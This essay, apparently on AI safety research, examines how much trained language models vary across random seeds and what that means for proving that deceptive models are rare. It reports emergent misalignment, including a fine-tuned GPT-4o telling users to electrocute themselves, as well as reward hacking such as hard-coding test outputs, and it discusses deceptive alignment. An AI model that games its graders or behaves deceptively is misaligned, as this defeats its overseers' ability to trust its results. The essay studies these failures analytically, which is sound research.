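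Loss on the training data can't reveal differences between runs that appear only on inputs outside that data. One could measure the barrier on other data, but would need to know in advance which inputs reveal the differences. For deceptive alignment, those would be inputs that present a real opportunity to misbehave, which trainers may be unable to construct convincingly.

Juneja and colleagues found a case of this in real networks. They easily found a curved path that connected a BERT copy from the syntactic group to one from the group that ignored word order and kept the loss on familiar sentences nearly constant. But the loss on unfamiliar sentences, which had the same words but different meanings, rose to a peak along this path. On the straight line between such copies, the loss on familiar sentences rose without a corresponding peak in the loss on unfamiliar ones, so neither loss was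 a reliable guide to the other.

Juneja and colleagues infer that the region of constant loss contains many models that rely on shared words, and that gradient descent nevertheless usually finds models that generalize better. If the worse models occupied more volume, this would count against the idea that training samples functions in proportion to their volume. But a curve passes through only a small part of the region, and they didn't measure the volume of either kind of model.

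## Language models pretrained several times from different seeds

Juneja and colleagues' BERT copies shared one set of pretrained weights, so their differences arose during fine-tuning. Pretraining comes earlier and takes far more computation, so few groups repeat it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the small BERT-Base model 25 times, using about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's training chips per run. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, used about 1,136 GPU-hours for one fairly short run of a model with 3 billion weights. They repeated only their most important comparison, with three seeds.

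Many pretraining studies don't repeat their training runs. *SPICE* (2026), on distributed pretraining, used one seed per setting to leave more computing time for tuning. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, which had up to 3.1 billion weights, and describes independent seeds as uncommon at that scale. In one setting with 1.3 billion weights, one of the three runs diverged (training broke down).

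Two larger sets of runs use models that predict the next word. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes and released all the models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion weights each with the Llama-2-7B architecture but did not release them.

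| Source | Model size | Full runs | What the seed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base | 25 | Initial weights and data order |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights | 10 per size | Initial weights and data order |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion weights | 3 | Initial weights and data order |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 10 | Initial weights only |

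Some methods take less compute than pretraining again from a new seed, but the models they compare share most of their training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Frankle and colleagues found that copies that split late stay in the same basin, so these methods don't show whether a model trained from a new seed would end up in a different one.

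### Equal accuracy with moderate agreement

Van der Wal and colleagues trained every Pythia model for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy was largely stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers; both were models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. But on four of the eight benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing, so stable accuracy on those four is little evidence that the seed doesn't matter.

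Individual answers were less stable. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random, picking each option as often as it usually does. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Models trained from different seeds ended with a κ of about 0.5.

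An invented example shows how this can happen at equal accuracy. Two models answer 200 questions with four options each, and each gets 120 right:

- Both are right on 95 questions.
- Each is right on 25 questions that the other gets wrong.
- Both are wrong on the remaining 55, and on 30 of these they pick the same wrong option.

The two models agree on 95 + 30 = 125 of the 200 questions, or 62.5%. If both use the four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so κ = (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Their scores are identical, but they give different answers to the other 75 questions.

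The seeds may disagree because they learned different rules, or because they are close to undecided on many questions, so that small differences tip the answer. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, but Jordan's results on image classifiers make the second plausible for a good part of the disagreement. Unfinished training doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all giving the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Over the same period, each run's answers moved closer to its own final ones, so the runs were settling on different sets of answers. Fine-tuning can also expose differences that these benchmarks miss, as Yang and Park found with Pythia copies of two of these sizes.

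Van der Wal and colleagues tested whether a run's outcome is predictable partway through. They summarized the weights at each checkpoint with a set of statistics and used these to sort the checkpoints into five states. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The method also mostly detects failures. At 160 million weights, where there were no outliers, the states explained only 3% of the variation in final accuracy.

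### How predictions converge and diverge during training

Multiple-choice answers hide how confident a model is. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models from different seeds give to the next token (a word or word fragment). They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

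D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summing over all possible next tokens s

and averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one seed gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both prefer the same token, so kappa would count them as agreeing, but the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Training went through four phases:

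- Until about step 16, every model gives almost the same probability to every token. The seeds are fairly similar because none of them has learned anything yet.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is and mostly ignore the context. The seeds quickly become more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models start to use context, each in its own way, and the seeds move sharply apart.
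- From about step 2,000, the seeds slowly become more alike again. This phase begins around the time the models form induction heads, which let them continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest level off and finish about as far apart as they started. Their loss fell throughout training, so each model was getting better at predicting the text even while its predictions diverged from those of models trained from other seeds.

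Agreement between seeds also varies widely by kind of word. By the end of training, models from different seeds agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differ more than they did before training. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on a grammar test. In the MultiBERTs they found only the last two phases, because the saved checkpoints start too late to show the earlier ones.

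The study used five seeds per size, and the five at 410 million weights included one of the two outliers. This outlier probably makes the larger models look less consistent than they usually are, so consistency may increase with size somewhat more than it appears to.

Some reconvergence is expected, though. Two models that predicted the training distribution perfectly would give identical probabilities, so models trained from different seeds tend to agree more on similar text as their fit improves. This doesn't apply to inputs for which the training data leave the answer open, as in the stars and moons example.

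### Runs with billions of weights

Madaan and colleagues trained each of their ten models on 210 billion tokens, in the same order every time. These are some of their results at the end of training:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
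| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 |

The variation is small, and it is largest on the benchmarks with the fewest questions. However, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a new initialization or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4%. The two results are compatible, because the best and worst of ten runs typically differ by about three standard deviations, which on ARC-Challenge would be 2.7 points. Allen-Zhu objects that differences of this size hide the effect of a better architecture. This makes designs hard to compare, but it doesn't show that the runs learned different things.

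Madaan and colleagues don't report how often their models gave the same answers, but Jordan's formula allows a rough estimate. If errors on different questions are independent, a standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag means that two seeds differ in correctness on only about 3% of questions. The same calculation gives about 18% for ARC-Challenge. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise, so the disagreement on HellaSwag could be as high as 10%. These models may agree more closely than the small Pythia models do, although the benchmarks differ.

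A smaller experiment suggests that the fixed data order did little to make the seeds more alike, at least in their loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with 300 million weights in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced most of the variation and most of the benefit of ensembling, which only helps if the models make partly different predictions.

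A bigger limitation is that Madaan and colleagues stopped training before some abilities appeared. Their models scored close to chance on MMLU. When they trained a single model with 13 billion weights for longer, its MMLU score jumped at about 800 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds can succeed and others fail around such a jump, so ten seeds all scoring 26% beforehand is weak evidence about whether they would all improve at the same point.

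Yamaguchi and colleagues varied both the initialization and the data order. Their three models with 3 billion weights, each trained from a different seed, averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on ten benchmarks. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one, scores ranged from 79.7% to 81.3%. On the part of BLiMP that covers words such as "any" and "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts, scores ranged from 58.5% to 66.5%. Scores on this part also changed a lot between checkpoints of the same run, so the gap between seeds may not reflect a lasting difference.

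#### A brief early phase with a lasting effect

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found some history dependence at this size. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained some models for 500 steps on strings of interleaved brackets. They then reset the optimizer and trained these models the same way as the others. The bracket phase raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, well above the 0.5-point spread between seeds. In single longer runs on two datasets, gains of 1.6 and 1.2 points remained after 100 billion tokens.

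The early phase may simply have given these models a head start. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that it saves at least 21 billion tokens of training, and a model further along the same path would also score higher. Showing that the two histories lead to different behavior would require comparing models at equal loss.

Smaller models responded less predictably. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated similar experiments three times in several languages, starting with models of 154 million weights. In some settings, the same early phase made training more efficient in one run and less efficient in another. Results for larger models also varied a lot. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that their own results were steadier because they used large batches, which make the gradient less noisy. If so, the difference comes from the training recipe rather than model size.

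### Whether variation shrinks with scale

Several results suggest that larger models vary less across seeds. Larger Pythia models reconverge while the smallest don't, the ten models with 7 billion weights had very similar scores, and larger models learned some skills more consistently in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But only the Pythia runs compare several sizes of fully pretrained model under nearly the same recipe, and they stop at 410 million weights. The studies of larger models used different data, batch sizes and amounts of training, so differences between their results may not be due to size.

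Failed runs don't follow the trend either. Both Pythia outliers were at the largest size, which would happen only about 4% of the time if every run were equally likely to be an outlier. An average over seeds can therefore become more stable as models grow while an occasional run still goes badly wrong, and an experiment with three seeds would usually not include such a run.

The tests are probably the most important limit. Benchmarks such as HellaSwag and BLiMP test ordinary facts and English, which the training text covers well, so they are poorly suited to finding differences like the one between the two groups of BERT copies. A stronger test would give fully pretrained copies of a large model questions on which two rules that both fit the training data give different answers. None of the four sets of runs in the table above came with such a test.

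No research paper seems to compare full pretraining runs of a model much larger than 7 billion weights, although laboratories may have unpublished results. Even the runs by Madaan and colleagues were short by current standards. Pretraining now often uses tens of trillions of tokens, around a hundred times as many as they used to train each model.

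## Fine-tuning experiments on misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so it is the easiest stage at which to test whether misbehavior varies between runs, as the grammar rules that models learn do. Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who published the finding in Nature in January 2026, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money when asked questions unrelated to programming.

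As in the stars and moons example, the training data are consistent with more than one rule. A model could fit them by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or by becoming malicious in general. If fine-tuning were strongly path-dependent, some seeds might lead to the narrow rule and others to the broad one.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions from eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with either correct or incorrect answers. They trained three seeds per dataset. Every incorrect dataset produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, and the correct ones did not. This suggests the effect is reliable, although three seeds would usually miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten.

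Later work often has no repeated runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, with one seed per combination, and note that their error bars leave out variation between seeds. Their results also suggest that the measure most studies report, the share of misaligned answers to a handful of questions, could hide such variation. They scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical shares on the usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind. Those pairs differed in their data or starting model, but models that differ only in seed could also have the same share and differ in this way.

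### A search for better-aligned solutions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs in which the model learns the bad data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps and varied the learning rate schedule. The rate fell smoothly in some runs and restarted or cycled up and down in others.

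If one schedule had reached a better solution, that run would have a higher alignment score than another run despite an equal or lower loss on the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore took all pairs in which the run with the lower loss also had the higher score, and recorded the largest gap. These are the gaps on questions that test for harmful answers, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Number of questions | Largest gap in "aligned" score | Largest gap in "harmless" score |
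|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The gap nearly vanished as the number of questions grew, so the large gaps on small tests were mostly noise. A gap caused by a different solution would have remained however many questions they asked. With 320 questions, the loss and the "aligned" score had a correlation of 0.84, so the better a run had learned the bad advice, the more misaligned it was in general.

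This is strong evidence for low path dependence, and it comes from real misbehavior in a fairly large model. Some of the schedules produced different loss curves early in training, but the curves later converged and the models ended up about equally misaligned. That is close to what Hebbar and Hubinger call minimum path dependence.

The starting model also predicts part of the result. Before fine-tuning on bad data, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the model. A linear model using only this activity predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. It predicted which questions would get bad answers rather than which runs would turn out badly, but strong path dependence should make even that difficult.

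Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. They measured the distance of each of 822 questions from the average training example in the starting model's internal activity. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each model.

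These results may not hold for training as a whole, for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, which is part of the recipe, so they tested sensitivity to the recipe directly and variation across seeds only indirectly. Second, every run started from the same pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable than newly initialized ones, and in Yang and Park's artificial world the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Copies of Qwen pretrained with different seeds might therefore respond differently to the same bad advice.

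### Small changes to the data

Other experiments found that emergent misalignment depends on seemingly irrelevant details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on the bad advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered within 40 good examples, and stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice, which at first looked like strong history dependence.

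However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. So the good advice had a lasting effect only when its answers were long. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. The form of those examples may also have contributed, which is worth checking.

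Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code for the model to complete, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tried.

Li, Dai and colleagues also questioned whether different datasets make models misaligned in the same way internally. Earlier work had computed a "misalignment direction", the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers, and found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different data. Cosine similarity can compare the directions of two models that share a starting point, and is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In one model, they measured an average similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice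 and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse.

Among datasets with the same format, the agreement extends to individual attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words). In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random sets of five heads would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries, though some heads may rank highly after almost any fine-tuning. When Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of a copy's top five heads, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 51% to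 13% for finance and from 39% to 23% for medicine.

None of these comparisons measures spread across runs, because the copies had different training data, so they don't contradict the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found between schedules. But if the length or format of the answers can change the outcome this much, a misalignment rate measured on one dataset is weak evidence of the rate on another, even when both contain the same advice.

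### Cognitive biases that change with the seed

Cognitive bias, a milder kind of bad behavior, gives a clearer example of variation between seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the normalized difference between the two answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

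They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to follow instructions, with three seeds each. The seed set the order of the data and the initial values of the small added matrices that they trained in place of the full weights. These are some of the results:

| Model and measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, extra weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
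| OLMo, letting one good trait color the whole judgment | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| T5, favoring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, accuracy on MMLU | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, accuracy on MMLU | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU would consider the three T5 models interchangeable, yet only one of them strongly favors its own group. The BERT experiment showed the same pattern. However, the table includes some of the most variable biases. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU's subject categories did, and Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation as moderate.

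They then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds, to compare the influence of pretraining and instruction data. The average distance between bias profiles was 1.18 for models with the same pretraining and 1.33 for models with different pretraining. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly come from pretraining. Pretraining did matter more than instruction data, but sharing it made models only about 11% closer, so the seed could still have a large effect. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of changing only the pretraining seed.

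### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In a 2026 Nature paper, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. This works only if the two models share a base model, so whether the trait spreads depends on the starting weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

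ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even an unrelated one, never moves the student against the change that created the trait, and usually moves it partly in the same direction. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and Δ may not have a similar effect on it.

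Two pretraining runs that differ only in their seed also end with different weights, so the calculation doesn't apply between them. The same fine-tuning data could transmit a trait to one model and not the other, and nobody could predict this by reading the data.

Many emergent misalignment datasets contain text written by language models, so hidden signals in that text might contribute to the misalignment. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues added two sets of chemistry answers written by people, one with the highest-rated answers to each question and one with the lowest-rated. Both sets caused broad misalignment, so emergent misalignment can occur without subliminal learning. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated.

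### Repeated runs with reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. It usually arises in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the rewards its own answers receive. A few researchers have repeated the same training recipe in this setting, and their results range from complete agreement between runs to wide variation.

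All five seeds in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) ended in reward hacking. The grader accepted 69.5% of answers before reinforcement learning and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. But more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so these runs were strongly pushed towards reward hacking.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared repeated runs with a precise prediction. In theory, the best policy for reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model is

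π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to question x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the grader accepts 10% of the time. Both get the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor, and 20% of rewarded answers are wrong before and after training. As β approaches zero, π\* becomes the starting distribution conditioned on the grader accepting the answer. This has the same form as the safety arguments that condition a prior on the training data, except that it concerns answers instead of whole functions.

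The model was a transformer with about 100,000 weights that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems. The formula predicts that the share of rewarded answers that were wrong would stay at its initial value of about 0.13. Instead, it ended between 0.02 and 0.08 in five of the ten seeds, between 0.14 and 0.22 in four, and at 0.56 in one.

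Training with one recipe thus reduced hacking in about half of the runs and increased it in the others. At three times the learning rate, hacking increased in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average, although the grader's reward was practically the same. In another version, where each problem had its own wrong answer, hacking decreased for all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and increased for all ten at the two highest.

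The toy model's results therefore vary across seeds and also depend on the training recipe. The dependence on recipe is more damaging to the prediction, because changing the learning rate reversed the direction for every seed, and the formula contains no learning rate. Li, Pandey and Chen attribute much of the departure from the prediction to shared weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, while training on problems that don't reward it makes it less likely again. When they gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer had an effect.

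*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of similar spread in a real language model. It trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems and subtracted a penalty when a monitor detected cheating, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. At one moderate penalty, cheating made up 30% of passing solutions with one monitor and 39% with another, averaged over 16 seeds each. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −36 to +18 points. If both sets of runs varied equally and independently, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 39 points between seeds. Runs spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of only 29 points, so the outcome was probably bimodal, with many runs cheating either rarely or almost always. However, this is an inference from the interval, and the prompt had told the model that hard-coding was acceptable.

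With a stronger penalty, cheating nearly disappeared, but some runs stopped writing code. Jiang and colleagues list the results for ten seeds with their own monitor. After 120 steps, one model wrote no code in any of 60 attempts, another wrote none in 87% of its attempts, and five wrote none in 5% or less. After 120 more steps, the first model's rate of attempts without code had fallen to 17%, while the second's had risen to 98%. A run that looks like a failure can therefore recover with more of the same training, so counting outcomes at a single step may give the wrong number of stable clusters.

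Most other experiments don't isolate the seed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that different models hack at very different rates after identical training, which is a difference between starting models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says its results come mostly from single runs and lists the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap.

### Deceptive alignment across seeds

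No published experiment seems to have measured how often deceptive alignment arises by chance across seeds. The deception score of Domingues and colleagues is the closest in name, but it compares a model's answers with reference answers and doesn't test whether the model behaves well in training to protect some other goal.

Deceptive models would be much harder to count than the models described above. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and a second set of tests can reveal a hard-coded solution. A deceptive model would do well on both, so researchers would need a way to recognize it from its internals, or a test that it mistakes for a real opportunity to misbehave. They would also have to repeat the part of training in which its goals form. If that happens during pretraining, agreement among a hundred models fine-tuned from the same weights with different seeds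 would show little about what another pretraining run would produce.

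## What variation across runs does to a guarantee from one assumed bias

Nobody has counted deceptive models across seeds, so for now an assurance that they are rare has to come from theory. Its natural form is a theorem. Let B be the set of functions that count as bad, such as the deceptive ones, and let π be the distribution that an assumed prior gives after conditioning on the training data. Then:

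if trained models follow π, and π(B) ≤ ε, training produces a bad model with probability at most ε.

The bound follows trivially from the assumed bias, π. Real runs follow the recipe's outcome distribution, Q, so the bound is useful only if Q is close enough to π by a measure relevant to the bound.

### Carrying the bound over to real training

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes:

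δ = max |Q(A) − π(A)|, over all sets A of functions

B is one of these sets, so its probability under Q can exceed its probability under π by at most δ:

Q(B) ≤ π(B) + δ ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 0.05, the bound for real training is 5.0001%, about 50,000 times weaker than the theorem seemed to give. A better derivation wouldn't tighten it, because training could move 5% of its probability from harmless functions to bad ones and δ would still be only 0.05.

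The same error weakens a pessimistic argument much less. By the same reasoning, Q(B) is at least π(B) − δ. If deceptive functions have 99.9% of the weight, as they would with a gap of 10 bits, and δ is 0.05, then Q(B) is still at least 94.9%. A moderately wrong prior can therefore support the claim that deception is the default, but not the claim that it almost never happens.

A different premise gives a much better bound. Suppose that no function is more than c times as likely under Q as under π, so that Q(f) ≤ c·π(f) for every f. Adding this up over the bad functions gives

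Q(B) = Σ Q(f) ≤ c · Σ π(f) = c·π(B) ≤ cε, summing over all f in B

With c = 10, one in a million becomes one in 100,000, which is still a strong guarantee.

Cryptographers use both bounds. A security proof for digital signatures may assume that the software draws random numbers from an exact distribution, but a real program stores the probabilities with limited precision. Bai, Langlois and colleagues point out in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography* that the additive bound helps only if the distance is smaller than the probability in question, while the ratio bound is useful even when c is large.

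The ratio premise is hard to satisfy, however, because a single function that training produces and π rules out makes c infinite. Bai and colleagues also describe measures that tolerate a few large ratios. One of them is the ratio Q(f)/π(f) averaged over trained models:

R = Σ Q(f)² / π(f), which gives Q(B) ≤ √(R·ε)

These are the resulting bounds when ε is one in a million:

| What one knows about Q and π | Bound on the chance of a bad model |
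|---|---|
| Total variation is at most 0.05 | 5.0001% |
| The average ratio is at most 10 | 0.32% |
| The ratio is at most 10 for every function | 0.001% |

### Why a high correlation establishes neither premise

Mingard and colleagues compared training with random sampling and found that the two probabilities of a common function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This doesn't show that c is about 10, because the guarantee depends on the ratio for the bad functions. Those are rare under π by assumption, and we can infer almost nothing about them from a correlation among common functions.

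Q and π can agree closely overall and still differ greatly on one bad function. Suppose π gives that function a probability of one in a million, but training produces it 1% of the time, and every other function is about 1% less likely under training than under π. The correlation between Q and π is then perfect among the other functions, and total variation is only 0.01. Yet the bad function is 10,000 times as common as assumed in the theorem. A million random samples from π also have a 37% chance of never producing it, in which case it wouldn't be among the functions found by both methods.

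The digit experiment itself gives rough lower limits on δ and c. Functions that a million random samples never produced accounted for 2.30% of the training runs. To estimate how likely π makes those same functions, one can divide the number of functions that appeared exactly once in the random sample by the size of the sample, which is a standard estimate of what a sample has missed. At most about 1,300 different functions appeared in it at all, so the answer is 0.13% or less. That puts δ at about 0.02 or more and c at about 17 or more. Even if a proof gave ε = 0, the additive bound would be no better than 2% on this task. (Some of the gap may come from the Gaussian approximation that stood in for random weights.)

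Matching average accuracy is even weaker evidence. Mingard and colleagues also compared training with the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical description of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average test error, 1.69%, was between that of random sampling and that of trained networks. But about 34% of the training runs ended in functions that did not appear in ten million samples from the kernel. Someone who chose the kernel as their prior because its average error seemed close enough would have a δ of roughly a third.

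Another reason all of these figures are lower limits is that the experiment distinguished functions only by their labels on 100 familiar images. Merging functions that agree on those images can reduce the measured distance between two distributions but never increase it. In the stars and moons example, suppose π gives the shape rule 90% and the location rule 10%, while training does the reverse. The measured distance would be 0 because both rules label the familiar images the same way, but the true distance would be 0.8.

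Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample functions with many test errors, but they conjecture that training is as unlikely to produce such functions as random sampling is.

### A rare cluster with a high rate of bad models

If outcomes are bimodal, a small group of runs can determine the overall risk. Suppose 90% of runs end in a cluster where one model in a million is bad, and the other 10% end in a cluster where one in five is bad. The overall rate is

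0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

or 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller cluster. A researcher could study models from the common cluster, work out correctly what bias produced them, and prove a bound of one in a million. The proof would be right about nine runs in ten and would leave out almost all of the risk.

This could easily happen without anyone being careless, because five training runs would all land in the common cluster 59% of the time. The proportions are realistic, since the smaller group of BERT copies contained 12 of 100 runs. However, nobody has shown that clusters of large models differ in how often the models are deceptive.

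The transfer bounds hold in this case, but they don't restore the guarantee. The common cluster's distribution is within 0.1 of Q in total variation, so the additive bound is about 10%, which is valid but five times too high. The ratio bound would need a c of at least 20,000.

### Many runs and one bad model

Developers train many models, and for some dangers a single bad one may be enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the relevant formula for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

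1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A trial here is one training run rather than one input to a program. If each run has a 1% chance of producing a bad model, 50 independent runs have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% chance of producing at least one. At the 2% rate of the clustered example, the chance is 63.6%. If the rate were one in a million, it would be 0.005%, so repetition is a serious problem only when the bound for a single run is already weak.

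Choosing among seeds also weakens a guarantee. If a developer trains 20 models and releases the one with the best test score, the released model can be bad only if at least one of the 20 is. Its chance of being bad is at most 20ε, compared with ε for a model picked without regard to score. The chance can approach this limit if bad models always score best, which is conceivable for models whose behavior is optimized to look good in training.

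The assumption that failures are independent needs its own justification. Butler and Finelli discuss systems in which several separately written programs vote, so that one program's mistake does no harm. The calculated reliability depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that neither experiments nor intuition can establish this at the very low failure rates required. The same issue arises if one model checks another. If each has a 1% chance of being bad, both are bad once in 10,000 cases when they are independent, but once in 100 when the fault comes from a pretrained network that they share.

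### What training more seeds can establish

One could give up on theory and simply train many models. Suppose n independent runs produce no bad model. The highest rate p that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

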